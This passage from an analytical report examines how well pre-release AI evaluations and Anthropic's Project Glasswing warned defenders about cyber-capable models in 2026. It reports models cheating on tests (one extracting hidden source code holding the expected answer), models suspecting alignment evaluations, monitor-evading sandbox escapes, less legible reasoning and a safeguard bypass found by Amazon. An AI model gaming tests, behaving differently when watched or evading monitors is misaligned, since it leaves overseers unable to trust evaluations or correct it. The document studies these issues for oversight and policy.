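A month later UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint. Shah reported that the checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies this version as the one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. If so, until UK AISI published the new results on 13 May, its public assessment described a weaker model than the one the partners were using. Anyone who relied on the first assessment received too weak a warning, even though the test was sound.

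Test results also depend on the software around the model, which gives it tools, helps it keep track of long tasks and lets it recover from mistakes. OpenAI calls this software the "harness". An attacker with a better harness than the tester's may get more out of the same model.

### When the model cheats

METR (2026) had better access than most testers when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June. It received the final version, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and written answers about risks inside the company, but it still could not produce a figure it trusted.

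METR measures a model's "time horizon", the number of hours a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts.

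| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range where METR trusts its tasks |

Neither extreme is obviously right. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do a programmer's job should count cheating as failure. But a security team would want to know if a model broke into its own test, because that shows some hacking skill. METR considered none of the figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress.

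UK AISI ran five models through 475 cyber tests each, and all five tried to cheat (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Their cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When testers asked afterwards, the models called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

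### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is testing it. On 2 December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems were weakening. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

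A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it, so the damage to a test depends on how far suspicion changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of 1,000 test runs, only 40 runs show its ordinary behaviour, and it misbehaves in four of them. The tester would report a rate of 0.4% instead of 10%. If suspicion made no difference, the tester would see 100 bad runs and get the rate right. Suspicion could also make the measured rate too high, since a model that thinks a network is simulated may attack it more freely than it would a real one.

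Anthropic has tried to measure how far awareness of a test shapes a model's behavior. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored the influence of that awareness in each transcript. Mythos 5.2 scored six or more out of ten on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Mythos Preview had earlier been found to privately consider the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts, but that figure comes from different tests, so it cannot show how fast suspicion is growing.

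UK AISI also tested whether models could escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. It told the models to escape while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is the better measure of its ability because it excludes refusals. The test did not measure how often a model would try to escape without being asked. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps.

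Raw reasoning is also becoming less informative. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that UK AISI estimates would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A tester with the same access as a year ago may now see less of how a model reaches its answers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than UK AISI had expected.

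A test that finds little misbehaviour can be hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassured METR, because OpenAI had noticed the misbehaviour and shared what it found. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR thought an ordinary pre-release test could not establish whether a model was doing this.

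The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that pre-release tests can no longer be the main check on a model. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and authorising them repeatedly. These steps would produce better evidence, but only after some of the warning time has passed.

### Was Mythos Preview exceptional?

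In its April system card, Anthropic described a "striking leap" in Mythos Preview's scores on many benchmarks. Its case rested partly on results that few outsiders could check, such as the ten fully patched programs the model had taken over completely. In June, Bruce Schneier (2026) called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He wrote that it had become common wisdom that Mythos was better than other models at finding software flaws, "which is just not true". He also thought there was something fishy about the company's data, and called its refusal to release details a big problem. Chris Drake, a reader, replied that without those details, Schneier could not know the claim about Mythos was false.

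Much of the disagreement comes from treating finding a flaw and exploiting it as the same skill. Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in a program, while exploiting it means working out how to use that mistake to crash the program or take control of it.

Later tests support Anthropic on exploitation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. Sceptics who saw no gap had often compared GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good, or had used benchmarks on which both models scored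 close to the maximum.

Schneier's doubts are much better founded about finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to run its models, and with that much funding, an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems any better than the earlier tools.

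Curl is an unusually hard test because so many people had already searched it for flaws. Other companies were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that Mythos Preview and similar models had done a year's worth of attack testing in less than three weeks. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered.

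Anthropic was right to warn people in April, though it claimed more than outsiders have been able to confirm. The difference affects what people should have done, because a jump in exploiting flaws means attackers can turn a known flaw into a working attack sooner, so everyone who runs software has to install updates faster, whereas a jump in finding flaws would mostly mean more work for software maintainers. Anyone planning on the old trend would have expected such a model around November, and so had seven months less to prepare than they thought.

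### What companies do with the findings

Accurate tests protect people only if developers act on the results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence of what companies did after outsiders reported problems. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings and classified 211 of them as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

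They then checked 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. The researchers also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, had some effect on government policy, and only one case involved binding action.

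Companies may still have acted on some of that 86% of serious findings, because a developer can fix a weakness without announcing it, or announce the fix without naming the people who found the problem. Publishing details of a fix can also help attackers. The study covers only published reports, so it misses findings that testers gave developers in confidence, which matter most for early warning. Developers could act on these more often, because a model is easier to change before release, or less often, because nobody outside is watching.

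The missing evidence is still a problem for the people a warning is meant to protect. A hospital that knows testers found a weakness in a model usually cannot find out whether the developer has fixed it. The study calls for formal rules for responding to findings and verifying fixes, like those in the food, drug and energy industries.

### Whether early access makes better forecasters

Someone who has tested an unreleased model knows what the public will learn next month, but this does not necessarily make them better than anyone else at predicting next year.

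UK AISI had tested dozens of AI models, many of them before release, and still underestimated twice within a few months how fast their hacking abilities were growing. In November 2025 it estimated that these abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. At the revised rate, abilities would grow about 34-fold over two years instead of eightfold. It is unclear whether the two models represent a new trend or a single jump.

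Outsiders did not obviously do better. Epoch AI's trend in benchmark scores would also have put the arrival of a model as strong as Mythos Preview months too late. In April, Anthropic's Jack Clark predicted that competitors would soon match Mythos Preview. His forecast has held up well, but anyone who had read the company's announcement could have made the same guess.

In a fair comparison, people with and without early access would forecast the same results on the same day, and both groups would be scored once the results were public. The comparison would have to leave out any model the testers had already used, since reporting a known score is not forecasting. None of these cases meets that standard, so they give little reason to trust a tester's view of next year's models over an outsider's. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests one reason testers' advantage might be small. When METR's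 own measurements failed, it relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which outsiders can follow too.

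## What the forewarned did with their time

Early notice protects people only if its recipients can finish the necessary work before the danger arrives. Supporters of confidential warnings expect a small, well-chosen group to do this faster than an alarmed public would. In the largest attempt so far, Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair important software before other companies had similar models. The recipients found flaws very quickly. Those who owned the code could also fix it quickly, but repairs that depended on volunteers fell far behind.

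### How Project Glasswing worked

When Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026, it offered up to $100 million in credits for running the model. It also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Partners were to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic budgeted about 25 times as much for the credits, which mainly paid for finding flaws, as for the donations meant to help volunteer maintainers deal with them. The ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because commercial partners pay their own engineers to make repairs, and Anthropic added its $35 million open-source fund in August. But for the first four months, volunteers had little new money to handle a much larger workload.

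Finding a flaw protects nobody until people have completed four more steps:

1. **Finding.** The model reads a program and produces a candidate, which is a suspected flaw.
2. **Checking.** A person reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is.
3. **Disclosure.** Someone writes a report and sends it to the people who maintain the program.
4. **Patch.** The maintainers write, test and release a fix.
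5. **Installation.** Everyone who runs the program installs the fix.

A company that scans its own code does the first four steps itself and hardly needs the third. With open-source software, Anthropic or a security firm it hired handles the first three, the maintainers write the patch, and users around the world have to install it.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. In October it merged the project into a programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

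### Companies repairing their own software

On 22 May, 45 days after the launch, Anthropic reported that its partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

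These numbers are for flaws found, and Anthropic gave no total for flaws fixed. It explained that publishing details before users had updated their software would help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold them, but the number of flaws partners had fixed would have revealed almost nothing to attackers.

The evidence of repairs comes from individual companies. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Some of the improvement may have come from extra staff time and free credits, since a company is likely to search harder when it has just received an alarming new tool.

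Companies without early access could also fix flaws quickly. In May Anthropic released Claude Security, which uses public models to scan a customer's code and suggest fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic did not say how serious they were, and Mythos Preview can find subtler ones. Still, owning the code seems to have mattered at least as much as having early access to a model.

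Mythos Preview helped one partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is the only prevented crime in Anthropic's May update. Patching software would not have stopped the theft, because it relied on impersonation.

### Volunteers and the growing queue

Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model estimated that 6,202 of the possible flaws it found were serious. By 22 May, outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, 1,094 of them serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

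Anthropic's public ledger includes flaws of every severity, so its totals are much larger. The first version, also dated 22 May, listed 1,596 reports to 281 projects. The newest, dated 2 November, covers other Claude models as well.

| Open-source flaws | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share of reports patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious only, 22 May | 6,202 | 530 | 75 | 14% |
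| All severities, 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| All severities, 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

These figures exclude the partners' 10,000 flaws, so dividing 75 by 10,000 does not show that people fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws.

In June Schneier called it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic had already offered some reasons: maintainers were still early in their 90-day window, some fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded, with some asking the company to send reports more slowly.

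The 90-day window explains less than it seemed to in May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that the dashboard showed 421 patches after Anthropic updated the ledger in late August. By then, more than 90 days had passed since Anthropic sent the 1,596 reports in the May total. Even if all 421 patches fixed flaws from that group, nearly three quarters of the group had no known patch. Some of the 1,596 reports were probably wrong, because Anthropic sent 1,129 of them without an independent check. But slow starts cannot explain a remainder this large, so overload is the likelier reason.

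Patching didn't speed up either. Maintainers patched about 3.4 flaws a day from May to late August, and about three a day from then until November. Over the whole period, Anthropic's models found about 91 candidate flaws a day, and the company sent about 21 reports a day. At these patching rates, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the flaws already reported. All these rates are rough because the company changed what it counted. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November after the company found that many reports duplicated its own earlier ones. Some overworked maintainers had therefore received reports of the same flaw twice.

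Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, also found problems with the ledger. It listed only 202 fixed flaws when the dashboard showed 421. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. This gives some reason to treat the partners' 10,000 serious flaws as a high estimate, at least if the model rated them, though maintainers may play down problems in their own programs. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone with the ledger can repeat its count.

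Eighteen of the flaws had already been fixed when Anthropic reported them. Maintainers or other researchers had evidently found them without its help. An attacker could do the same, so a flaw that Anthropic has told nobody about may not stay secret.

### Which step used up the time

In the formula for usable margin, analysis here covers checking the flaw, clearance covers the wait until somebody reports it, and response covers both patching it and installing the patch. Anthropic publishes an average only for patching, which takes two weeks for a serious flaw. In May, that average could include only the minority of flaws that maintainers had finished patching, so the typical flaw probably takes longer.

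The danger date is also uncertain. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, or December 2026 at the earliest. But several developers already had models with similar capabilities by August. August is a pessimistic date, because an attacker would still have had to get past those developers' safeguards.

The following calculation compares two flaws that the model found on 7 April. One is reported after 14 days, and the other is still unreported on 2 November, like most of Anthropic's candidates. Once reported, each takes two weeks to patch, and the patch takes 60 days to install, as in the earlier invented example.

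| | Reported after 14 days | Unreported on 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and waiting for a report | 14 days | At least 209 days |
| Patch | 14 days | 14 days |
| Installation (assumed) | 60 days | 60 days |
| Total | 88 days | At least 283 days |
| Margin if the danger date is 1 August | 28 days | −167 days or worse |
| Margin if the danger date is 2 December | 151 days | −44 days or worse |

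For the slow flaw, the queue before disclosure took up about three quarters of the time. If comparable models had taken the full 12 months to spread, until June 2027, owners could have absorbed that delay and still had up to 138 days left. But Anthropic's rivals had no reason to wait for the queue to clear, and the value of the head start depended heavily on how soon they caught up.

Hiring more people to check findings would shorten only part of the queue. By November the security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports through them. Some of the remaining flaws duplicated known problems, and many real ones were still waiting to be sent. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without the independent check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for raw findings. This gets flaws out of Anthropic's queue sooner but leaves maintainers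 to check them.

Once Anthropic had reported a flaw, further delay came from the maintainers. By November they had responded to 3,635 reports, and more than 1,400 were still unanswered. Infosecurity Magazine reported that maintainers remained overwhelmed even as some prominent sceptics among them came round to AI tools. To help them, the Linux Foundation and several large companies launched Akrites, which will coordinate repairs and maintain important programs that no longer have a maintainer.

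Nobody has measured how widely the patches were installed. Mythos Preview, for example, found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, a program that billions of devices use, which would let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers fixed it, but devices without the update remain vulnerable. Anthropic warns in its ledger that a patch does not guarantee wide installation. According to OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, Akrites aims to judge itself by how many people have installed a patch instead of how many patches it has published. That would be a much better measure of whether early knowledge protected anyone.

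### No comparison group

Even a perfect count of patches would not show how many attacks Glasswing prevented. If criminals never exploit a repaired flaw, the repair may have stopped them, or they may never have found the flaw or wanted to use it.

Records of actual attacks are only indirect evidence of whether defenders patched in time. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 1,061 published flaws that people had found with any AI tool, not just Mythos Preview. It found evidence that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all published flaws. The low rate could mean that defenders patched in time, but attackers use only a small share of flaws whoever finds them.

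The danger may also not have arrived during the months covered. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks hackers, concluded that most AI-enabled attacks in the first half of 2026 added to existing methods rather than replacing them with fully autonomous ones. If so, partners were still preparing for attackers who had not yet appeared, and their results cannot show how well the preparations would work.

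A fair test of whether early access sped up patching would compare the April partners with similar organisations that lacked it. The 150 organisations that joined in June are an imperfect comparison for the two months before they joined, because the groups may differ in more than access. Anthropic chose its first partners because their software was unusually important, and firms like Apple and Google had strong security teams long before April. If they patched faster than a water company, early access would be only one of several possible explanations.

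Anthropic could learn more from the thousands of confirmed flaws that it cannot report at once. Among flaws of equal severity, it could choose at random which to report first, then compare how soon maintainers patched them and whether anyone exploited the others in the meantime. This would add no delay beyond what the shortage of staff already causes, though the most dangerous flaws should still go first.

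### The warning to the banks

Officials also used what Anthropic had told them to warn the largest US banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met bank chiefs on 7 April to make sure the banks were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) names the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase, which already had the model, could not attend.

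Since Anthropic announced the model that day, the meeting made the warning more forceful but gave the banks no extra time. A chief executive is more likely to act on a personal warning from the Treasury secretary than on a software company's blog post, especially with the Fed chair in the room. By Proctor's standard, the warning was explicit and reached people with the authority to act. It also had some effect abroad, or at least other authorities were taking similar steps. The Bank of Canada met the country's major lenders about Mythos on 10 April, and the Bank of England reportedly planned a similar meeting.

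The public first heard about the American meeting from anonymous sources. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, then confirmed it on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The officials issued no statement, and Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* says the meeting left no written record.

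The missing record could matter in court. Directors of American companies can be personally liable if they ignore clear signs of a serious risk, and no court has decided whether a private warning from Bessent and Powell would count as such a sign. If a bank that attended were hacked, neither its shareholders nor its directors could easily prove what officials had told its chief executive. Notice & Comment proposes that officials send each bank a confidential written summary, which the bank would pass to the board committee responsible for risk. This would keep the warning private but make it harder for the bank to forget. But lawyers can later demand written records, so officials might say less.

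No public figures show what the five banks did next, and banks rarely discuss their defences. They may have patched systems or cancelled risky projects, but they had reason to act after 7 April even without the meeting.

### Britain's public advice

UK AISI tested the same model and included advice for everybody in its published evaluation. The institute told organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access to their systems, configure them securely and keep comprehensive logs. It also directed them to Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that helps organisations protect themselves against common attacks.

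None of this advice required secret knowledge, and a competent security manager would have given most of it years earlier. Early access let UK AISI explain why the work had become more urgent. A manager asking for money to replace an old server could now point to a government test in which an AI model took over a simulated company network. According to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), the British science ministry and the Cabinet Office made a similar case in an open letter to business leaders, citing both Mythos and UK AISI's evaluation.

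UK AISI had also published a piece with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on 30 March about how defenders could use and prepare for advanced AI, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports. It is unclear whether the piece, which came out eight days before Anthropic's announcement, was a discreet early warning. The date the institute received the model is not public, and news of Mythos had leaked in late March, so the timing may be a coincidence.

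The British approach reached small firms that officials would not have contacted individually. It gave them less help than Glasswing gave its partners, because general advice cannot specify which line of code a company should fix. It is unknown whether many firms followed the advice. They could at least tighten access controls and keep better logs without waiting for a report from Anthropic's queue or from anyone else.

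### Who warned whom before the June suspension

Anthropic began selling Fable 5 on 9 June. Soon afterwards, researchers at Amazon found a way round some of the product's safeguards against hacking, and Amazon raised the alarm that month. Amazon had privileged access as a Glasswing partner and is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that Amazon gave officials its report and that at least five other unnamed companies also called them. Officials told Fox Business that these companies had been testing the release too (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'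 triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

| When | Who gave the warning | Who received it | What it concerned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | Anthropic | US government | The planned release, to which officials did not object | Axios |
| 9–11 June | Amazon's researchers | Anthropic | The way round the safeguards | Herrera and Nolan |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy | White House officials, then Bessent | The same problem, and the hacking abilities of all leading models | Herrera and Nolan |
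| 11–12 June | At least five other companies | Senior officials | Fable 5 | Axios |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The administration | Anthropic | A national security threat, with 90 minutes to withdraw both models | Axios |

Accounts of the last conversation differ. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government gave no details of the threat, while an official said the administration had spent hours that morning asking the company to withdraw the model. David Sacks, by then a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or take the model down, and that he refused. It is also uncertain whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's opinion.

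Amazon's researchers found the problem in a product that any customer could use, within two days of its release, so the discovery did not depend on early access. Their restricted access did help with a comparison, because they gave the same work to Mythos and Opus, according to a security expert quoted in Willison (2026). Being a trusted partner probably mattered more for getting the warning to the Treasury secretary so quickly, since an independent researcher with the same result would not have had a scheduled call with the White House.

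Those who did have early access were calmer. The US government, UK AISI and private testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic expected people to find narrower ones and had said so at launch, so Amazon's discovery was consistent with the earlier tests. Officials who knew those results could have asked how narrow the discovery was before ordering a shutdown.

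The alarm appears to have been much greater than the problem warranted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that other security experts made the same point in an open letter. An official said the government ran its own tests.

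Officials may have had other reasons to act besides Amazon's warning, which reached people who were already considering restrictions. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method, though it was unclear on what evidence, and Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it. The NSA had also been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Relations between Anthropic and the administration had soured after the company added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for Mythos. The additions included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China.

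Jassy had told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all leading models worried him, including those of Anthropic's competitors, but the order that followed applied only to Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level set by Mythos. That may have been true of the underlying models, but it has little bearing on a bypass that gave users no more than those other models already offered.

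The suspension also took a tool away from defenders. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners for security work, and they lost it along with everyone else. The government let a set of American organisations have it back on 26 June, two weeks after the suspension, but overseas partners had to wait longer. The order didn't cover the older Mythos Preview, so most Glasswing work could presumably continue. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the precedent would keep American models out of defensive research.

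To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers fixing ordinary mistakes. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale of jailbreak severity. The first of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's discovery would have scored close to zero on that criterion. Officials could have checked this on 12 June by giving the same task to an older model.

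## Who was left out, and who gained from knowing first

Supporters of Project Glasswing expect it to protect everyone who uses the repaired software. Critics suspect the organisations on the list keep most of the benefit while everyone else carries the risk. Those who had to wait in 2026 included a US government agency, the European Union's institutions, and many small firms and volunteer programmers.

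### CISA's nine-week wait

CISA, the civilian agency that helps federal offices and infrastructure companies defend their networks, heard about Mythos Preview early. At the launch on 7 April, a company official said that Anthropic had been briefing CISA and the Commerce Department on the model's risks and benefits, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). But later that month, Axios' *Scoop* reported that CISA had no access to the model, although CAISI was reportedly testing it and the NSA, which hacks foreign networks, was using it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

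DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA got full access to the model around 10 June. On 11 June, Kelley (2026), in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, still described talks about letting the agency use it to scan federal networks. CISA may have received the model before officials had agreed what to use it for. DiMolfetta's sources said the agency still had no clear guidance from the White House a week later.

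By early July CISA was checking government code with Mythos, according to Stanciuc's *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* (2026). CPO Magazine reported that, according to anonymous sources, the agency's testers had already found a "large number" of flaws. This is the best evidence that the wait mattered. If those flaws were already in the code in April, CISA could have started finding them nine weeks sooner. The wait took up more than half of the time between the announcement and August, when several other developers had similar models. But the sources did not say how serious the flaws were, and an older model might have found some of them. No public report links an attack on a federal agency to the delay.

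It is unclear who was responsible for the delay. CISA had lost roughly a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and the president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more full-time jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Acting director Nick Andersen told Congress that the agency's resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios could not establish whether the turmoil had slowed CISA's efforts to get the model. A short-staffed agency would also have got less out of early access, so the nine-week delay may overstate what CISA lost.

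### Europe's negotiations

By May, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. UK AISI was the only public body in Europe that had tested the model. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the Commission's AI Office, told the European Parliament on 6 May that her staff's analysis showed significant capabilities, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Her staff could read what Anthropic and UK AISI had published, but they could not try the model on European systems.

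OpenAI then offered the Commission its own hacking model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company was also contacting member states.

At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, which may partly explain the delay that followed. ENISA got that model only in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then Anthropic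 had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not access (Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI*, 2026).

The harm to Europe is mostly feared rather than documented. Sioli worried that other models would soon have the same abilities and put pressure on Europe's defences. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the same hearing that frontier AI was not "security's doomsday", and said companies were already using less sophisticated models to patch their software successfully. ENISA also had an alternative to Mythos 5. According to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), a Commission spokesman said the agency had received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before it got Mythos 5.

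Europe had other problems besides access to a model. Six of the 27 member states had not yet written NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in essential services, into national law. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, told the hearing that Europe must not forget "to do the basics". A power company that was not installing updates would have gained little from ENISA's tests.

### Waiting for somebody else's repair

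Volunteer maintainers were in almost the opposite position from CISA. When Anthropic reported a flaw to them, they learned exactly what was wrong with their program and how to reproduce it. But most had no way to run the model, so they could not use it to check a patch or look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. The documented harm is overwork, which led some maintainers to ask Anthropic to slow down. More warnings would not have helped them unless someone also gave them time or money.

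Small firms that write no software learned about Mythos Preview from the public announcement and then waited for their suppliers' updates. Many also depended on CISA, which security teams at infrastructure companies have often looked to for news of threats and advice on what to do first, as Axios noted. CISA could not test the model, so a small water company had no adviser who had used it, while a large bank could hire one or might already be a partner.

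The fear is that attackers will strike these firms before the repairs arrive. Nobody has yet traced such an attack to how Anthropic chose its partners, but that is weak reassurance if the new kind of attack hasn't started yet. The firms did get some protection from Glasswing, since anyone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's fixes.

### Hirshleifer's distinction

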